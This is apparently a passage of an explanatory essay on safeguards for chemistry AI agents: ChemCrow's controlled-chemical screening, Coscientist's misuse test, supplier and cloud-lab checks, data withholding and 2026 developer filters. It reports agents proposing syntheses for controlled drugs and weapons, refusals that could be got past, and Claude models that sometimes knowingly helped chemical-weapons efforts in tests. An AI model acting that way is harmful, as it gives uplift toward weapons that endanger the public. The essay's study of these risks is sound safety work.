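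Bran and colleagues compared the new dye that ChemCrow helped to find with the molecules used to train the prediction model. Its three closest relatives had similarity scores of only 0.385, 0.380 and 0.373. This suggests that even a molecule's closest relatives in a large collection can score only just above 0.35. Bran and colleagues do not state which fingerprint they used, however, so these scores may not be exactly comparable with those from the safety check.

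The same comparison shows that molecules with similar structures can behave differently. The dye's closest relative absorbed light most strongly at 347 nanometres, 11 nanometres from the dye's own peak, but the third closest, with almost the same similarity score, peaked at 415. Toxicity can also change sharply with a small change in structure. A chemist can therefore use a similarity score to decide that a molecule deserves a second look, but not to establish that it is dangerous or safe.

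### What screening by list can and cannot do

Checking a substance against a list works best when the danger is already known and the substance has been correctly identified. The check is quick, gives the same answer each time, and does not depend on GPT-4's knowledge of toxicology. It can stop a careless user, or an agent that comes across a dangerous substance while working on something else. ChemCrow had no such check in April 2023, so adding one was a clear improvement.

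The main weakness of the check for controlled chemicals is that its list includes only substances experts have already chosen. The similarity warning extends the check to some unlisted substances, but structural resemblance is a rough guide to toxicity. The hazard lookups, ExplosiveCheck and SafetySummary, also depend on a substance already being in PubChem. They would have found no record of ChemCrow's new dye, and users could easily mistake a missing record for evidence that a substance is safe.

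The lists also cover only one kind of misuse, chemical weapons. Drug laws use separate lists, so the THC question from the April preprint would still not produce a match. The convention's definition of a weapon also depends largely on the user's purpose, which cannot be determined from a molecule's structure.

Many people have good reasons to ask about listed substances. An export official can consider those reasons, but ControlledChemicalCheck stops manufacturers and safety researchers as well as would-be poisoners.

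The similarity warning is likely to cause more false alarms than the exact match, because every entry on the lists gives a harmless molecule another chance to score above 0.35. Dangerous requests are also presumably rare. Bran and colleagues report no error rates for the check, but suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious and that the check gives a warning for 5% of the harmless ones. Every 10,000 requests would then produce about 500 false alarms and at most one true one, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the molecules that deserve attention. Without error rates, it is hard to judge whether 0.35 is a good compromise.

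### Human review and the partial release of the code

Bran and colleagues also cite human oversight as a safeguard, writing that any automated chemical platform has "a heavy level of review and control by human operators and chemist experts". This could protect better than the software, because a chemist can ask what a substance is for, notice that a request makes no sense and refuse to load an ingredient. But Bran and colleagues do not say who reviewed ChemCrow's four robotic syntheses, what the reviewers looked at or whether they turned anything down.

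ChemCrow's request for permission before starting the robot is a much weaker safeguard, because it goes to the user. It gives someone who made an innocent mistake a chance to stop, but someone who wants the product can approve the request. Review at RoboRXN is also limited to work done there. ChemCrow can return a procedure as text, and the platform's staff cannot control what a reader does with it elsewhere.

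The researchers also limited the public version of the program, releasing 12 of the tools. In the notes to an earlier release of the ChemCrow package, the developers attributed the omissions to "API usage restrictions and dual-use concern." An API lets one program use another, and the owner of a service can restrict who uses its API and how. In the notes to a later release, the developers cited only the API restrictions and linked to an online demonstration. The reference to dual use was dropped without explanation, as it had been from the paper.

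The restrictions alone could explain much of the gap. The reaction classifier is commercial software, and IBM's service requires registration. The notes do not match the reasons to particular tools, so it is unclear whether the developers ever withheld a tool only because it might be dangerous.

The partial release limited what people could do with the package as downloaded. It limited the general method much less, because the paper describes every tool and the program is designed to accept new ones. The authors also cannot supervise how people run or change published code, so its checks mainly protect users who want them. Downloading ChemCrow does not give anyone access to the robot, RoboRXN, however, and IBM can refuse a request whatever version of the program sent it.

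## Coscientist and the argument over chemical weapons

On 11 April 2023, the day the ChemCrow preprint appeared, three chemical engineers at Carnegie Mellon University finished a preprint about a similar system. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described a GPT-4 agent that could look up a reaction, plan it and run it on a robot. The engineers also asked the agent to make illegal drugs and chemical weapons, to see whether it would refuse.

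*Nature* published the revised version that December. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) named the agent Coscientist and added a fourth author, Ben Kline of Emerald Cloud Lab, a Californian company that runs experiments for remote customers.

### A planner with four commands

Coscientist centres on a copy of GPT-4 called the Planner, which can use four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to a second language model, which searches the web, reads some of the pages and returns an answer. PYTHON runs code for calculations. DOCUMENTATION finds the relevant parts of an instrument's manual. EXPERIMENT runs code on the instrument, or gives a written procedure for a person to follow.

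Coscientist's loop is much like ChemCrow's, but its tools are more general. ChemCrow gets its synthesis routes from a specialised planner, whereas Coscientist reads about reactions online (about half the time on Wikipedia) and writes its own code for the robot.

In the main demonstration, the researchers gave Coscientist a plate of ingredients and a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes between small wells. They asked for a Suzuki and a Sonogashira reaction, two standard ways of joining carbon-containing fragments with a palladium catalyst. Coscientist searched for suitable conditions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the program. It got one command wrong, for a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data ended, so it consulted the manual and corrected the program. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction. People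 moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions during the run.

The cloud lab, Emerald, had a much smaller part. It ran Coscientist's code only to analyse a sample of caffeine, and an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Neither version of the paper reports a synthesis there.

Boiko and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could improve a reaction by learning from earlier results. They used two published datasets that gave the yield for every combination of conditions, so they could look up the result of each choice instead of running it. GPT-4 had 20 attempts, enough to try 5.2% of the combinations in one dataset and 6.9% in the other. The researchers scored each attempt as follows:

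normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (best yield − average yield)

If the average yield is 40% and the best is 90%, a choice that gives 80% scores 0.8. Random choices score about zero. GPT-4's scores rose with successive choices, and on the Suzuki dataset it did better than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for such problems. This is relevant to misuse because adjusting a reaction that works badly is one of the skills beginners lack. But the test used a table of results, so GPT-4 did not have to deal with spills, clogs or ambiguous measurements.

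| | ChemCrow | Coscientist |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 18 in the journal version, many of them specialised chemistry software | Web search, Python, instrument manuals and experiments |
| Hardware | RoboRXN, IBM's synthesis robot | A liquid handler and Emerald Cloud Lab |
| Reactions performed | Four one-step syntheses on the robot | Two palladium-catalysed reactions on the liquid handler |
| Misuse testing | Isolated examples in the first preprint | 11 prompts about illegal drugs and chemical weapons |
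| Safeguards | Automatic check for controlled chemicals, added by October 2023 | GPT-4's own refusals |
| Public code | 12 of the tools | A simplified version |

### The misuse test

Boiko and colleagues took the substances for their misuse test from Schedules I and II of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which cover the most tightly controlled drugs, and from a list of known chemical weapon agents. They identified the substances by common name, systematic name, CAS number or SMILES string and recorded whether Coscientist went ahead with detailed planning.

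Coscientist offered a synthesis for four of the 11 prompts and tried to consult the documentation needed to carry it out. It refused five others, including codeine, after a web search turned up more information about the substance. It refused heroin and mustard gas immediately. The researchers made none of the substances.

Boiko and colleagues called the 36% result "alarming", but it combines chemical weapon agents with illegal drugs, and willingness to help with one is weak evidence of willingness to help with the other. The sample is also so small that one different answer would have moved the figure by nine percentage points.

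The test also measured only whether Coscientist would produce a plan, not whether the plan would work. Its plans for harmless substances were sometimes wrong. In the preprint, its synthesis of the sweetener aspartame left a methyl group off the product. In the *Nature* paper's test of seven ordinary compounds, the version with web search and GPT-4 earned full marks for four, including aspirin, but only just passed on ibuprofen. The models without web search all got ibuprofen wrong. Carrying out the dangerous plans to check them would have been irresponsible, so nobody knows how good they were.

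The seven refusals are not very reassuring either. Boiko and colleagues thought a determined user could get past some of them, and that Coscientist would be less likely to recognise danger in an unfamiliar compound.

The Coscientist team called on OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers to make "the strongest possible efforts" on safety. They also recommended that specialists approve potentially sensitive experiments, that a separate model screen for new compounds with harmful structures, and that developers protect such systems against tampering. They considered fully monitored cloud labs safer than machines that are merely connected to the internet, because the major cloud labs screen and monitor customers' work. This view was not wholly disinterested, since Emerald's staff had helped with the preprint and one of them became a co-author, but it is still reasonable because a company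 that runs experiments for customers can refuse a request.

The *Nature* paper devotes much less space to safety. The main text has a general paragraph on dual use and refers readers to a "brief dual-use study" in the supplement. But the researchers had become stricter about releasing their code. In April they had promised to release the code, data and prompts with later versions of the paper, but in December they said they would release everything only once the United States had developed regulations for AI and its scientific uses. Until then, they offered a simpler program. They also noted that others could reproduce the results with publicly available software for building agents, so withholding the code probably delayed imitators only a little.

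### Would an agent make a weapon easier to obtain?

Campbell, Herington and Andrew White describe misuse as a chain of steps in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, also from April 2023. Someone who wants to do harm must settle on a method, design or choose a substance, make it, test it and deploy it, and failure at any step ends the attempt.

The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 20% chance of finding a workable plan, and then a 10% chance each of getting the materials, making the substance and using it. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 5,000. An agent that raises the chance of finding a plan to 80% makes success four times as likely, but still only 1 in 1,250. If the agent also raises the chance of making the substance to 30%, the overall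 chance is about 1 in 400. If the group cannot get the materials, better planning makes no difference.

Much of the dispute is about which of these steps an agent affects. An expert group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spent 2025 studying AI, and in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) it argues that the effect could extend well beyond planning. Illicit synthesis has always required precursors, equipment, suppliers and tacit knowledge, which is the skill in fixing, improving and scaling up reactions that chemists acquire through practice. AI tools can now help find routes, choose reagents and improve conditions, which reduces the skill and time that planning takes. Agents can also link stages that a person previously had to coordinate. If an agent is connected to a remote laboratory, the user could "in principle" have a complex molecule designed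 and made without touching the ingredients.

The words "in principle" are an important qualification. The OPCW group notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. It bases its case mainly on reviews of the technology and cites no trial of what beginners can achieve. The experiments with ChemCrow and Coscientist do not show this either, because experts had set up the equipment and supplied the ingredients, and the reactions were well known.

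Many chemists who build such systems take a calmer view. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025), about a language model trained for chemistry, makes the usual argument that the model mostly organises existing knowledge, which people expert enough to misuse it could probably find anyway. This argument, like the 2024 defence of ChemCrow, is more persuasive about experts than about beginners. Someone who can find a paper but cannot tell which of its methods would work may gain a lot from a program that chooses one and explains it.

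OpenAI made a better argument for calm in 2023, when it said of GPT-4 that knowledge is not enough without materials and equipment. Making and handling a highly toxic substance without being killed or caught is also difficult, and a written plan does not provide ventilation or practice. The OPCW group replies that remote laboratories could supply some of what is missing. That is true, but using one also involves the laboratory's operator, who can see the order.

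Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, gives some support to both sides. Campbell and colleagues cite it as an example of a group with moderate resources, between ordinary members of the public and governments. The cult did not need a language model, so a committed group could already get the knowledge. But such groups do exist, and they are the most likely to benefit from better advice because they may already have money, premises and some training.

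The sceptics have the better case for the systems of 2023. No one showed that ChemCrow or Coscientist helped anyone obtain controlled materials or produce a dangerous substance. The agents' effect on planning is less certain, because neither team measured how much its agent helped beginners. The argument from physical obstacles holds only while laboratories and suppliers keep those obstacles in place.

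### Screening by laboratories and suppliers

Governments have traditionally looked for weapons programmes by monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment. This still works when someone sets up a private laboratory, because they have to buy the ingredients. It works less well when a cloud lab holds the stock and the customer sends only instructions. The OPCW group therefore wants digital checks as well. These could include verifying users' identities and, where appropriate, their employers and purposes; screening requests for prohibited substances; and keeping records of submitted jobs.

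Cloud labs are a good place for such checks, partly because there are few of them. The group cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that identified 15. Cloud lab staff can also compare a request with the customer's earlier orders, which ChemCrow's automatic check cannot do.

Synthesis planning software is harder to control. Some companies offer it while doing little or nothing to verify users, and anyone can install the open-source programs on their own computer, where no company sees the requests. The group recommends that the OPCW keep a list of vendors, make them aware of the risks and encourage them to adopt safeguards. The recommendation is modest, but the OPCW needs to know who the vendors are before it can do much else.

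The group also proposes a list of warning signs. Some would be useful, such as an attempt to acquire a scheduled chemical with no legitimate reason. Others would flag many honest chemists. Drug companies, for instance, routinely do rapid work on new intermediates, so that sign means little unless somebody knows who the user is.

In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) go further and propose regulating the people who build and use research agents. They argue that developers should put safety before autonomy. Developers would need certification, and users would need training and a licence, as drivers do. Committees like those that approve clinical studies would oversee the research, and human experts might have to approve each use of a critical tool. Agents would start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and gain freedom as they met safety targets.

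These proposals suit universities and companies, which already have safety committees and can refuse access to equipment. They would do little to stop someone working alone with open-source software. Tang and colleagues concede that worldwide enforcement would be difficult and that more thorough checks would make agents slower. They argue for precautions but did not test attacks on existing systems, so their article does not measure the danger.

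Their criticism of safety testing is more immediately useful. They point out that existing benchmarks for scientific agents test only whether a system refuses malicious requests. Coscientist's 11 prompts had the same limitation. An agent can pass such a test and still cause an accident during a legitimate experiment, for example by following a correct procedure that produces a toxic gas.

### Withholding hazardous data

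Campbell and colleagues wanted to intervene earlier, before anyone has a dangerous design. They were thinking of programs, like the one that generated 40,000 toxic candidates in 2022, that learn from measured properties of known molecules. If the people who publish such data left out or blurred the most hazardous part, others could still train useful models on the rest.

The aim is a model that makes much larger errors in the sensitive region than elsewhere:

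average of (prediction − true value)² for sensitive molecules ≫ the same average for other molecules

The simplest method is to omit the sensitive entries, but a model may extrapolate from the remaining data, and the publisher cannot control how well it does so. Campbell and colleagues therefore tried adding random errors, or noise, to the sensitive entries. Noise in the measured values should scatter a model's predictions but leave them right on average. Noise in the descriptions of the molecules should also bias the predictions, because it weakens the relationship the model is meant to learn.

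They tested this first on points from a simple curve, then on artificial data with 50 input variables, and finally on real measurements of lipophilicity, a molecule's tendency to dissolve in an oily liquid rather than water. They treated molecules above a chosen lipophilicity as if they were dangerous. To add noise, they replaced these molecules with others of a given Tanimoto similarity, the measure ChemCrow uses for its warnings. Mild noise meant a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, and strong noise meant 0.1 to 0.2.

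In the lipophilicity test, changing the molecules made the model worse in the sensitive region, while changing only the measured values did little. Omitting the sensitive data also worked well and is much simpler, but the publisher cannot adjust its strength. The researchers did not try these methods on toxicity data, so they remain a promising idea for people about to release a new dataset.

Withholding hazardous data offers much less protection against an agent like ChemCrow or Coscientist. Both can search the web, so they can find published facts that were missing from their training data. They also plan syntheses largely from ordinary reactions, which nobody could sensibly withhold because chemists need them to make medicines and dyes. Governments and companies cannot take back data they have already published.

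Withholding data also creates a safety risk because, as Campbell and colleagues stress, accurate toxicity predictions help chemists avoid making something harmful by accident. A model made deliberately bad at recognising poisons would also be bad at warning people about them. The researchers also accept that governments could recreate the missing data, and they intend the method to hinder people with fewer resources.

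### Developers' safeguards in 2026

Language models have improved a great deal since these arguments began, and at least one leading developer no longer assumes that its models give little help. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic treats several of its Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company's assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on the harder question of whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

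Anthropic's view of its models differs greatly from the claim that a model merely organises what people could find anyway. But that view covers chemical and biological weapons together, and the evidence behind it seems stronger for biology. In the most recent automated test that MCNAIR identifies in this area, a model has to design RNA sequences. Success on that test is almost no evidence that a model can help someone make a toxic chemical, which involves different materials, equipment and skills.

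The safeguards also focus more on biology than on chemistry. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has blocks on high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant blocks lifted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Blocking a whole subject avoids having to guess each user's purpose, but a similar block on chemistry would shut out the students and drug researchers for whom ChemCrow was built.

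The same page cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. Anthropic fears advanced models could speed up these programmes. The debate over ChemCrow was mostly about beginners. The argument that materials and handling are the real obstacles is less reassuring when applied to governments, which already have chemists and laboratories.

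Safeguards can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as not being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not run its blocking filters on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Those filters concerned biological weapons, but filters for chemical weapons could fail in the same way.

The most direct recent evidence on chemistry comes from tests of models that operate a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found in February that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in these tests. Bran and colleagues had warned in April 2023 that a model's refusals become fragile once it has tools, and the finding suggests that this was still a problem almost three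 years later. The finding concerns the models' willingness to help and does not establish that their help would have been enough to make anything.

There is less evidence of actual misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven categories include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so the lack of a chemical weapons category does not prove that nobody tried.
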